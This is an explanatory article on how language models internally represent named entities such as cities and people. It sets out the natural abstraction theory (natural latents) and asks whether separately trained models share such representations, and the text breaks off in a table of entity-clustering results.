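# How language models represent specific named entities, and whether different models represent them alike

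## What is a named entity to a language model, and what would it mean for two models to agree about one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A named entity is one particular thing with a name, such as a person, a city, an organisation or a film. Models trained on enough text complete many sentences about such things correctly, so something inside them must represent Barack Obama or Paris and connect that entity with facts about it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, look for these representations. They mostly study openly released models with roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

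We can also ask whether models trained separately by different teams represent the same entity alike. One theory, the natural abstraction account, predicts that they will when information about the entity recurs across many sources. To test this, we need some idea of how a model handles a name, and we have to decide what "alike" means.

### From a prompt to a prediction

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates factual recall with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in". A good model continues it with "Hawaii".

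A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several. Some words can be represented either way. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "table", which can be a single token or "ta" followed by "ble". Suppose each of the five words in the prompt is a single token. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Llama 2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, every vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

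A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At each position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and then adds in a weighted mix of what those positions hold. The other part, the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), works on each position separately. Its units are neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe a neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the incoming hidden state and one that the neuron writes back. If neuron $j$ has detecting vector $u_j$ and writing vector $v_j$, then in the simplest design the block adds

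$$\sum_j \sigma(u_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

to the hidden state $h$, where $\sigma$ is a function that holds poor matches at or near zero. These blocks contain about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

Both parts add to the vector and never replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write layer $\ell$ as

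$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition, and where the formula leaves out some rescaling. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask what each layer contributed to it.

In the Obama prompt, the position of "Obama" starts with a vector for that word alone. Attention in the early layers adds information about "Barack" from the previous position, and the MLP blocks add more. Information about an entity tends to collect at the last token of its name. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because these models process text in one direction. A model can't attach information about Seattle to "Space" before it reaches "Needle", since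 the phrase might have been "Space Jam" or "Space Station". Most experiments therefore use the hidden state at the final token of a name as the model's representation of the entity.

Later attention layers carry some information about the man from the "Obama" position to the position of "in". *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found this two-step route in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "in" into one score for each item in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Basic training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. It doesn't supply a list of entities or labels showing that two names belong to one person.

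### Entities, mentions and kinds

A mention is one occurrence in text of words that refer to an entity. The same words can refer to different entities. Sakata and colleagues point out that "Obama" may be Barack or Michelle, and "Georgia" a country or an American state. An entity can also have more than one name, as with "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", which are the same team. So the vector that a model looks up for the word "Obama" cannot yet be its representation of a particular person, because the model also has to use the context to determine which one is meant.

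A kind, such as city or river, is much easier to learn than an individual member because it has many members. Someone who has read about many rivers can say a good deal about a new one. Someone who knows about cities in general can infer that Paris has streets and probably a mayor, but they can learn that it is the capital of France only from text about Paris or France.

This is close to a philosophical principle, the identity of indiscernibles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* gives its weakest form, that no two objects share all their properties, and notes that this is trivially true. It is trivial because "being identical with Paris" counts as a property, and only Paris has it. For a language model, the interesting question is whether the text about two things differs once such properties are excluded. The text about Paris differs enormously from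 the text about Rome, but the text about two hamlets with one line each in a gazetteer may differ only in the name and coordinates.

A model can learn little about an entity from its name alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to J. S. Mill the view that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, so a town could properly still be called "Dartmouth" even if it no longer stood at the mouth of the Dart. Whether names contribute anything more is disputed, but a model cannot work out from the letters of "Paris" that the city has the Louvre. A surname may suggest a country, though, and "Dartmouth" suggests a river, so an experiment that seems to find knowledge about an entity may be detecting only what the spelling suggests.

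Two models could also agree about an entity only in the sense that they refer to the same one. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) argues that what a word refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers, not on what a particular user believes. In its example, Luke had never heard of the mathematician Peano until he read a false sentence crediting him with the proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke can now refer to Peano, although his only belief about him is wrong. If the paper is right, two models might both refer to Peano even if their internal representations have nothing in common, so agreement in reference is very little evidence that they represent him alike.

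### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict some property, such as the country a city is in. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, then picks the answer with the highest sum. Sakata and colleagues trained one to predict which entity a mention referred to, and it reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of around 0.9 in the five models they tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 2-13B. Such a result is evidence that the information is present and easy to extract, but it does not show that the model uses it, since a hidden state can carry information from earlier layers that no later layer reads. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the property, such as the spelling of place names. Barez and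 colleagues recommend, as one check, training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for a linear classifier.

A causal intervention changes an internal activation while the model runs, to see what the output depends on. Yona and colleagues took one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, and multiplied its activation by −3. Recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their normalised scale, while recall about Donald Trump barely moved, at 0.996. Such effects were less consistent in other model families. A common variant, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. Busigin and Pinter gave Llama 2-7B the word "poor" split into "po" and "or", which it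 reassembles well, and "error" split into "err" and "or", which it reassembles badly. They then copied the output of one early attention block from the "poor" run into the "error" run. The late hidden state then resembled that of "poor", and over 6,409 such pairs the swap closed 53% of the gap between a failed run and a successful one. But when the two words shared their first fragment and differed in the second, as with "folder" and "food", the same swap closed only 1%, so the result depends on which inputs the experimenter compares. A null result is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job when the first one is missing.

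Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units to study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \quad \text{with most } a_j = 0.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each direction $d_j$ is an SAE feature (some papers write "latent") and $a_j$ is how strongly it is active. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Greek, Russian and other languages, and in a picture. When the researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. So an SAE can reveal candidate features that nobody thought to look for, and researchers can then test them with interventions. But an SAE cannot give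 a complete inventory. Anthropic called its millions of features a small subset of the concepts in the model. The dictionary is also not unique. Barez and colleagues report that when an SAE is retrained on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. If one model's SAE has a feature for Paris and another model's does not, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

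### Three senses of agreement

Two models trained from scratch by different laboratories could agree about Paris in three senses. They could encode the same information, so that a probe can recover from either model's hidden state at the word "Paris" that the city is in France and is a capital. They could put Paris in the same position relative to other entities, say near Lyon and far from Nairobi, even if the raw coordinates differ. Researchers test this with similarity measures that compare distances or neighbours. Or they could have matching parts, so that a neuron, a feature or a circuit (a group of connected components that together do some job) in one model has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same mentions and affects the output in the same way.

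Information can agree while arrangement and parts do not. Here are the activations of two invented models for four cities.

| City | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Lyon | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Rome | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−3, 1) |
| Milan | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−3, −1) |

Model A has one neuron per city. Model B has only two neurons. The first is positive for French cities and negative for Italian ones, and the second is positive for capitals and negative for other cities. A linear probe can recover the country from either model. On A, the probe adds the first two neurons' values and subtracts the other two, while on B it only needs the sign of the first neuron's value. Probes can also recover whether the city is a capital, and which city it is, from both models.

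A and B arrange the cities differently. In A, every city is the same distance from every other, √2. In B, Paris is 2 from Lyon, 6 from Rome and about 6.3 from Milan. Their neurons don't correspond either. Setting A's first neuron to zero erases Paris and leaves the other three cities unchanged, and no neuron in B does this. Setting B's first neuron to zero makes Paris coincide with Rome, and Lyon with Milan.

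Two models can also have the same distances between entities without having matching neurons. If we rotate all of B's vectors by 45 degrees, every distance stays the same, but each neuron now responds to a mixture of country and capital status. Barez and colleagues note that nothing in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so two real models could differ there by a rotation and have identical distances. Inside an MLP block, the function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that a rotation would destroy, so it makes more sense to look for matching neurons there. Conversely, two models might each have a neuron for Paris but place different cities close to Paris.

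The literature often uses the word "universality" for these senses without distinguishing them. Barez and colleagues separate a weak form, in which models share algorithms or recurring computational patterns even if they encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves converge. They judge the weak form better supported and report that recent studies found the similarity scores used to support the strong form to be fragile. Neither judgment is about named entities. One of their main examples, a circuit that continues any repeated sequence of tokens, is useful on almost every text, so finding it in many models would not tell us whether those models share anything specific to Paris.

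## What does the natural abstraction account predict about unique objects?

The natural abstraction account holds that many different kinds of mind in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because some summaries of the environment are useful to almost any mind that has to predict it. This gives a reason to expect that two language models that give the same answers about Paris also have something in common internally. We can't assume this from their answers alone. Two theories can make the same predictions and still posit completely different things, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, and the same problem applies to neural networks.

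Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalize a version of this idea. They ask when one agent can be certain that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, without knowing what those concepts are. Their answer concerns information, only one of the three senses in which two models could agree about Paris.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose we observe a system in parts, X₁, X₂ and so on. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the observations but that we don't observe directly. For example, a coin's bias is latent because we see only the flips.

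A latent satisfies mediation if the parts are independent of one another once we know its value. For example, the early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help us predict the later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

A latent satisfies redundancy if we can work out its value from any single part. *Natural Latents* gives the example of a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches, where we can tell the bicycle's colour from almost any patch that shows some of it.

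A natural latent satisfies both conditions. If the parts are separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent. We can measure it in any chunk, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about a distant chunk from the motions of the molecules in this one.

Either condition is easy to satisfy without the other. A complete description of the gas satisfies mediation because it leaves nothing to predict, but nobody could reconstruct it from one chunk. The number 7 satisfies redundancy because we know it whichever chunk we look at, but knowing it doesn't help explain why the chunks resemble each other. To satisfy both conditions, a natural latent has to contain everything the parts share and nothing specific to one part.

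### The theorem

The central result has a short proof in the exact case. Let L be a variable that we can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. Let M be any variable that satisfies mediation between X₁ and X₂. Then L is a function of M.

Fix a value m of M. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well. So for any possible value l of L (assuming that we can list the possible values),

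$$P(L=l \mid m) = P(f_1(X_1)=l \mid m)\,P(f_2(X_2)=l \mid m) = P(L=l \mid m)^2.$$

The only numbers that equal their own squares are 0 and 1, so once we know m, we know the value of L for certain. This means that L is a function of M. Less formally, any information that X₁ and X₂ share must be contained in M, and L is information that they share.

Now take two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

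- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations.
- They divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- In each agent's model, that agent's latent satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" direction follows from the proof above, with Bob's latent as M. This direction requires the two agents to make the same predictions, because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be equal in Bob's model as well as in Alice's.

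For the "only if" half, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which amounts to memorising half of the data. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Bob could equally use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, we must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob's latent must contain the information in Alice's natural latent, but it can contain much more. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they hold the same information, possibly encoded differently.

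### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real observations rarely determine anything perfectly, so the theorem would be of little use if it broke down at the first small error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy. H(L | X) is the uncertainty about L that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. A fair coin flip that we haven't seen yet has one bit. A commentary on the paper, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, proves the result with a few lines of algebra about such quantities. One way to write the approximate version is

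$$H(L \mid M) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid M) + H(L \mid X_1) + H(L \mid X_2).$$

The term I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information that the two parts still share once we know M. It is zero when mediation is exact.

The inequality holds because the uncertainty about L given M has two parts. The first is what would remain after also learning X₁, which is at most H(L | X₁). The second is the information that L and X₁ share given M. Since X₂ nearly determines L, this second part is at most the information that X₂ and X₁ share given M, I(X₁; X₂ | M), plus an error of at most H(L | X₂). If all three terms are small, M nearly determines L.

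*Natural Latents* gives a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Let L be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines L exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The general theorem counts this error twice, so it guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about L. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate, as in the inequality above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

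This version allows errors only in mediation and redundancy. It still assumes that both agents make exactly the same predictions, which no two trained models do. That may not matter much in practice. Lorell ran the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on measurements of about 150 iris flowers, and each run sorted the flowers into groups. If the two runs had made identical predictions about new flowers, the theory would have guaranteed that one run's labels left at most 0.37 or 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the other's, depending on which run's labels were used to predict the other's. Their predictions differed, but the actual uncertainty was still only 0.22 bits, out of about 1.57. This is encouraging, but it is one small data set, and both runs used the same program.

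### Three coin flips and a thousand

Some systems have no natural latent. One example is three flips of a coin with an unknown bias, where each flip is one part of the system. The bias satisfies mediation, but a single flip isn't enough to determine it.

No other variable is a natural latent here either. A natural latent would have to be a function of the first flip and also a function of the second, and the two functions would always have to give the same value. Since every combination of heads and tails can occur, the functions must give the same value for heads as for tails, so the latent is a constant. A constant satisfies mediation only if the flips are independent, and they aren't. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, one head raises the probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3. Allowing small errors doesn't help, because the latent would then have to be roughly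 the first flip itself, which can't be determined from the other flips.

We can split 1,000 flips into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500. Each half gives an estimate of the bias that is typically within about two percentage points of the truth, so the two estimates nearly agree. The halves are also independent given the bias. The bias, to that precision, is therefore an approximate natural latent. The case of three flips differs only in having larger errors.

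We divided the flips into two halves rather than a thousand separate parts because the 501st flip on its own is still uninformative. A thousand single flips do satisfy a weaker form of redundancy, which only requires that we can recover the latent when we leave out any one part. But the bound on the error grows with the number of parts, so large chunks usually give a much better bound. According to *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, redundancy across two or three chunks is enough to establish that two agents' latents match.

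### One chair, many dogs

Much of the motivation for the account comes from how people learn words for kinds of things. Small children learn what "dog" means from a handful of examples, far too few to pick out one concept from all the possible ways of sorting what they see. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that children must do nearly all of the narrowing down of possible meanings before they hear the word, and that different people must end up with much the same candidate meanings.

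For a kind such as dogs, the natural parts are its members. We want a latent that holds the general properties of dogs, so that individual dogs are roughly independent given those properties. A single dog is too small a part because it may be atypical, for example by having three legs. So each part has to be a large random set of, say, a thousand dogs, and any two such sets will show nearly the same general properties.

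This doesn't work for a unique object like Paris, because we can't collect two sets of Parises to compare. If the account applies to Paris, the latent must be shared across different parts of the city, or across different moments or descriptions of it.

A wooden chair, for example, has two natural latents, each belonging to a different way of dividing it up.

Suppose the parts are the chair's states at widely separated times. Its geometry (how the legs, seat and back fit together) hardly changes, so we can determine it from the chair's state at any one time. People move the chair, and after long enough we can't infer its later position from its earlier one. The geometry is then all we can learn about the later state from the earlier one. It satisfies both conditions, so it is a natural latent over time.

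The parts can also be the leg, the seat, the back and so on, all at one moment. If we know the chair's geometry and see how one leg is placed, we can work out where everything else is. Given the chair's overall position and orientation, the small vibrations left in each piece are roughly independent, so position and orientation are a natural latent over the pieces at that moment. This holds only for someone who already knows the geometry, and it ignores heat flow and sound, which connect the pieces in other ways.

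On this view, the chair is a single object because these two latents exist. If its legs came off and moved around separately, neither latent would exist, and there would be less reason to treat the chair as a unit.

The colour of a car is like the chair's position, since we can tell it from any patch of the bodywork. The genome of a tree is another example, since a laboratory could sequence it from almost any piece of the tree. These are latents across the features of one object. They contain facts about this car or this tree, whereas a latent across many trees would contain facts about trees in general. Wentworth and his colleague tried each version as a theory of what nouns mean, then decided the two are not equivalent. They still thought latents across objects were right for nouns, but latents across features seemed better suited to adjectives.

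A proper name such as "Paris" is a noun, but it refers to a single object, so a latent shared across many objects cannot explain it. The account can instead treat Paris as a collection of facts, each of which we could recover from many different sources. We then have to compare two models fact by fact, since they may agree on which country Paris is in but not on the length of its sewers.

### Texts as parts

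A text-only language model learns about Paris only through texts. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss this case, but we can treat the texts as the parts. A fact satisfies redundancy if a reader could work it out from any typical set of texts about the city. Mediation requires that the sets are independent given the latent, so the latent must include all the information that one set gives about another. This includes patterns of wording as well as geography. If half of all articles about Paris use the phrase "City of Light", for example, a reader of one set learns to expect the phrase in the next.

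Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that there is one yes-or-no fact about an entity, that both answers are equally likely beforehand, and that each text reports the fact correctly with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the texts make their mistakes independently. Someone who reads one text will be wrong 10% of the time. Someone who reads five and believes the majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are, which has probability

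$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9%.

We can put these error rates into the earlier inequality, where the parts are two separate sets of texts and M is any variable that makes the two sets exactly independent.

| Texts in each set | Chance that the majority is wrong | Uncertainty about the fact, given one set's majority | Most uncertainty that M can leave |
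|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.07 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.004 bits | 0.008 bits |

The fact initially has one bit of uncertainty. With one text in each set, M is guaranteed to leave at most 0.94 bits of it, which is almost no guarantee. With five texts in each set the guarantee is strong, and with eleven the fact is almost certain to be present in M.

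This depends on the mistakes being independent. If one journalist makes an error and four others copy it, all five texts are wrong, and reading all five is no better than reading one. The texts then share the journalist's report rather than the fact. So the number of texts about an entity can greatly overstate how much redundancy there is.

To apply this to a trained model, let X₁ be the texts about Paris in its training data, X₂ some texts about Paris it has never seen, and M whatever the model has stored in its parameters. If training has extracted everything from X₁ that helps predict X₂, then M satisfies mediation. Any fact that a reader could recover from each set alone is then a function of M. The same is true of a second model, even if it was trained on different texts about Paris, so both models must contain the fact.

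This version requires each model to have learned thoroughly, but it doesn't require the two models to make identical predictions. Thorough learning is also a demanding condition, but we can check it to some extent. The error in mediation is how much better the model would predict new texts if it had its old training texts in its context. If a model was trained on an encyclopedia article about a town but still answers questions about the town much better with the article in its prompt, it has not met the condition for that town.

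### Predictions

The account predicts that models will share information about entities that many texts describe. If a fact about Paris recurs across many reasonably independent texts, any two models that have learned well from such texts should both contain it. They may differ in what else they contain, because the theorem guarantees only a shared core of information.

Agreement between two models is a weak test by itself. If both answer that Paris is in France, then both contain that information, and we can conclude this without a theorem. A more demanding test would look at how agreement varies. If the account is right, agreement should be higher for facts that many independent sources repeat than for facts that appear once, even among facts about a single entity. It should also persist when the two models learn from separate collections of text, provided that each collection is large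 enough.

The theorem guarantees nothing about barely described entities. A hamlet with one line in each of three gazetteers is roughly like the coin with three flips. The theorem doesn't predict that models will disagree about the hamlet, though. Two models may have trained on the same gazetteer line and both remember it. They may also agree because both know what hamlets are usually like, or because the name looks Welsh, so similar representations of an obscure place are not by themselves evidence that the models agree about the place itself.

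The natural abstraction account treats two latents as the same if each is a function of the other, whatever those functions are, so it doesn't predict that models will have matching geometry or neurons. By this standard, models A and B in the earlier table of four cities have equivalent latents for the city's identity, even though their distances and neurons differ. If experiments show that real models also have matching geometry or neurons, that will need another explanation, such as similar architectures and training methods.

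Two models can hold "the same information" even if a probe can find it in only one of them. Cryptographers use functions that anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse. If one model stored a fact plainly and another stored it after scrambling it with such a function, the information would be identical in the mathematical sense, but no probe would find it in the second model. Real models presumably don't encrypt their information about Paris, because they have to use it. But the theorem doesn't rule this out, and when critics raised the point, Wentworth agreed that the theory doesn't address how minds encode their abstractions.

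The theorem also doesn't establish that a network will represent a natural latent as a separate concept. Texts about Paris have something in common, but so do texts about Paris in winter and texts about Paris by one particular travel writer. A model with limited capacity can't keep a separate summary for every such collection, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones it will keep. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect natural latents to be useful. A natural latent is the smallest summary that keeps everything relevant to predicting one part from another, which should suit a system with an internal bottleneck. It is also the largest summary that we can recover from every part, which should suit a system that can't depend on any single input. Both reasons seem plausible for language models, which have to compress a huge amount of text and have to handle prompts that could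 contain any piece of it. Experiments have to settle whether the models work this way.

### Does the choice of parts decide the answer?

Redundancy depends on how we divide up the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, both on the left or both on the right. If we describe them by their two positions, we can work out the side from either one, so the side is redundant. Physicists also describe pairs of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In that description, the centre of mass determines the side and the distance gives no information about it, so the side isn't redundant.

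Wentworth replies that space and time provide a preferred way to divide things into parts. What happens in each small region is one part, and a description that mixes distant regions is not a reasonable starting point. This works quite well for chairs and gases, but it doesn't obviously exclude something as ordinary as a centre of mass.

Text has no spatial layout, but it comes in documents, which have different authors and dates. Dividing text by document seems sensible, and the division is the same for any two models even if their tokenizers split words differently. But it is a choice, and if the parts were single sentences instead, very little information about Paris would be redundant, since most sentences about the city don't mention which country it is in.

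### No single atom reveals a dog

A more serious difficulty is that some information can be obtained only from many parts together, and from none of them alone. Information theorists call this synergistic information. The state of any one atom in a dog is also compatible with its belonging to a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" is synergistic rather than redundant across the atoms. A larger piece, such as a fragment of DNA, would be enough to show that the animal is a dog, but larger pieces don't always help. In a precisely built machine, the position of one arm may be compatible with several quite different states of the whole.

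Wentworth accepts the problem and treats it as open. The strong redundancy condition, that we can recognise an object from any single part, is too strict for most everyday concepts. The weaker condition, that we can recognise it with any one part missing, is too lax, because we could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He wants a condition between the two, for example that we can recognise the dog from most random samples containing 2% of its atoms.

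That condition fails when stated so simply. One can encode a message across many parts so that any 2% of them reveal it but any smaller number reveal nothing. Each part of such a code has to hold an extraordinarily large amount of information, though, so limiting the size of each part might fix the problem. Wentworth hopes it would but doesn't claim to have shown it.

The objection has some force for texts about an entity, but less than it has for atoms. Suppose one article mentions that the author of a certain novel was born in Lyon, and another names the author. A reader needs both articles to work out where the named person was born. If the person is famous, any large set of texts will contain articles of both sorts, so the birthplace is redundant across sets even though it isn't redundant across articles. If the person is obscure, there may be only one article of each sort. Any division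 of the texts that separates the two articles then leaves the birthplace out of both sets, and the theorem doesn't apply. Synergy therefore strengthens the prediction that the guarantee fails for obscure entities. It also suggests that, as entities become more obscure, the guarantee will fail sooner for facts that a model must put together from several places than for facts stated in one sentence.

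### Which texts are about Paris?

The definition can also look circular. To find the general properties of dogs, we took large sets of dogs and asked what they had in common. But to collect the sets, we already had to know which animals were dogs, and the account was supposed to explain that.

Wentworth replies that clustering algorithms have the same circularity but resolve it. A typical one starts with a guess about where the clusters are. It assigns each data point to the nearest cluster, recalculates each cluster's centre from the points assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Membership and centres each depend on the other, but through two different equations, which together with the data usually have only a few solutions. A definition is viciously circular when the second equation just restates the first, so that anything would satisfy both.

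This seems right, but it leaves open which features the algorithm should compare, since animals that are similar in colour may differ greatly in DNA. Wentworth answers that dogs form a cluster on almost any broad selection of features, including face, fur, bark and genome, so the exact selection doesn't matter much. This is itself a kind of redundancy, which some concepts will lack.

The same circle appears with unique objects. To treat texts about Georgia, the country, as the parts, a learner first has to separate them from texts about the American state. It could do this as a clustering algorithm does, alternating between using what it knows of the two places to sort the texts and using the sorted texts to learn more about the places. With many texts, the sorting should be easy, because those that mention Tbilisi rarely mention Atlanta. With two minor officials of the same name and a few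 lines about each, there may be two stable solutions, one that separates the two people and one that merges them. Two models could reach different solutions, and they would then differ in how many entities they distinguish before we could compare how they represent each one.

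## How does a model recognise one thing under different names?

A model can learn about an entity from many texts only if it connects those texts. Besides keeping the two Georgias apart, it has to link articles that call the same basketball club by different names. So the relevant number of texts for the natural abstraction account is the number the model can link to the entity, which may be well below the number that exist.

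Sakata and colleagues divide the problem into ambiguity, where one name could refer to several things, and variability, where one thing has several names. They measure a name's ambiguity as the entropy of what it refers to across a collection of text. In their data, "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and to the river 12 times, an entropy of 0.32 bits. "Oxford" refers to the English city 26 times, to its university 13 times, and to a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each, an entropy of 1.72 bits.

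Variability is the average difference in spelling between pairs of an entity's names. The difference between two names is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "Emmy" into "Emmys" takes one added letter, and the longer name has five letters, so the difference is 0.2. The basketball club Saski Baskonia, which also appears in text as "Taugrés", has a variability above 0.8.

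### Putting a name together

Most names reach a model as more than one token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski found in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) that this was true of 87% of the names in a standard collection from news text. "Mandelbrot", for example, is split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", none of which has a relevant meaning.

Researchers call the joining of such pieces into words detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes detokenization as a core process in language models.

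The experiment that swapped activations between "po|or" and "err|or" comes from Busigin and Pinter's study of this joining in Llama 2-7B. They found that it happens in two steps. An early attention block carries a weak signal about the first piece to the position of the last piece, and the following MLP block combines this signal with the last piece. Swapping the attention output did almost nothing for "folder" and "food" because both words begin with "fo", so attention carries nearly the same signal in each. Swapping the MLP block's output instead closed 53% of the gap.

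Words split into more pieces take a few more layers to assemble. The model mostly assembled two-piece words within the first three of its 32 layers and six-piece words within the first seven. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, though some models took up to ten layers. When a model fails to join the pieces, it can fail to recognise the word at all. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2-7B continued much as it does after the whole word "advanced", for example with "technology". But after "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

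The experiment used only ordinary words that the tokenizer can also represent as single tokens, because Busigin and Pinter needed the whole word's hidden state for comparison. "Mandelbrot" has no single token. Models probably join the pieces of names in the same way, but this experiment can't establish that.

Two other studies looked at names directly and seem at first to disagree. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read nearby tokens from a hidden state in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. In "Star Wars", for example, a probe at the position of "Wars" could soon recover little trace of "Star", or even of "Wars". Other positions didn't show this drop.

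Morand and colleagues took the hidden state from the last token of a name and had the same model generate the full name from it. The model's only other input was a trained vector that served as the instruction. The best models (Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3) reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. With random strings of three tokens, Phi-2 reproduced only 9%. So the last token's hidden state contains a good deal of information about the whole name, far more than it does for arbitrary text.

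The two results are compatible if the early layers replace a name's tokens with a representation of the whole name, from which the model can later work out the spelling. This is an inference from different models and methods, but it also fits another finding by Morand and colleagues, that how often a name occurred in text predicted success better than how many tokens it had. A model that simply copied the tokens would presumably do best on short names, regardless of how often they occurred in text.

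The last token doesn't hold everything, however. Phi-2 reproduced 93% of names when the original sentence was available. Attention gives a model access to the earlier tokens, so no single position has to hold the full spelling.

### Do mentions of one entity cluster together?

Once a model has assembled the name "Georgia", it still has to determine which Georgia is meant. Sakata and colleagues tested this with 164,516 English sentences that mention 7,877 entities. If a model distinguishes entities well, its hidden states for mentions of one entity should be close together and separate from those for other entities.

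The researchers gave the model each sentence twice in a row and used the hidden state from the second copy, because a name at the start of a sentence would otherwise come before the words that make its meaning clear. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it gives the model more help than ordinary reading does. They also left out entities with fewer than five sentences, so the results don't cover obscure ones.

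For each entity, they averaged its hidden states to get a centre, then assigned every mention to the cluster around the nearest centre. Suppose ten mentions are of Barack Obama and five are of Michelle Obama. Eight of his are assigned to his cluster and two to hers, along with all five of her own. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity. His cluster has a purity of 1, because all eight mentions in it are his, and hers has a purity of 5/7, or 0.71. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions assigned to its own cluster, which is 0.8 for him and 1 for her. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.89 for him and 0.83 for her.

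They then plotted F1 against ambiguity, and separately against variability, and took the area under each curve, which in effect averages over easy and hard names. The table shows results for each model's best layer, followed by three baselines. FastText is an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

| | Ambiguity | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
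| Llama 2-13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
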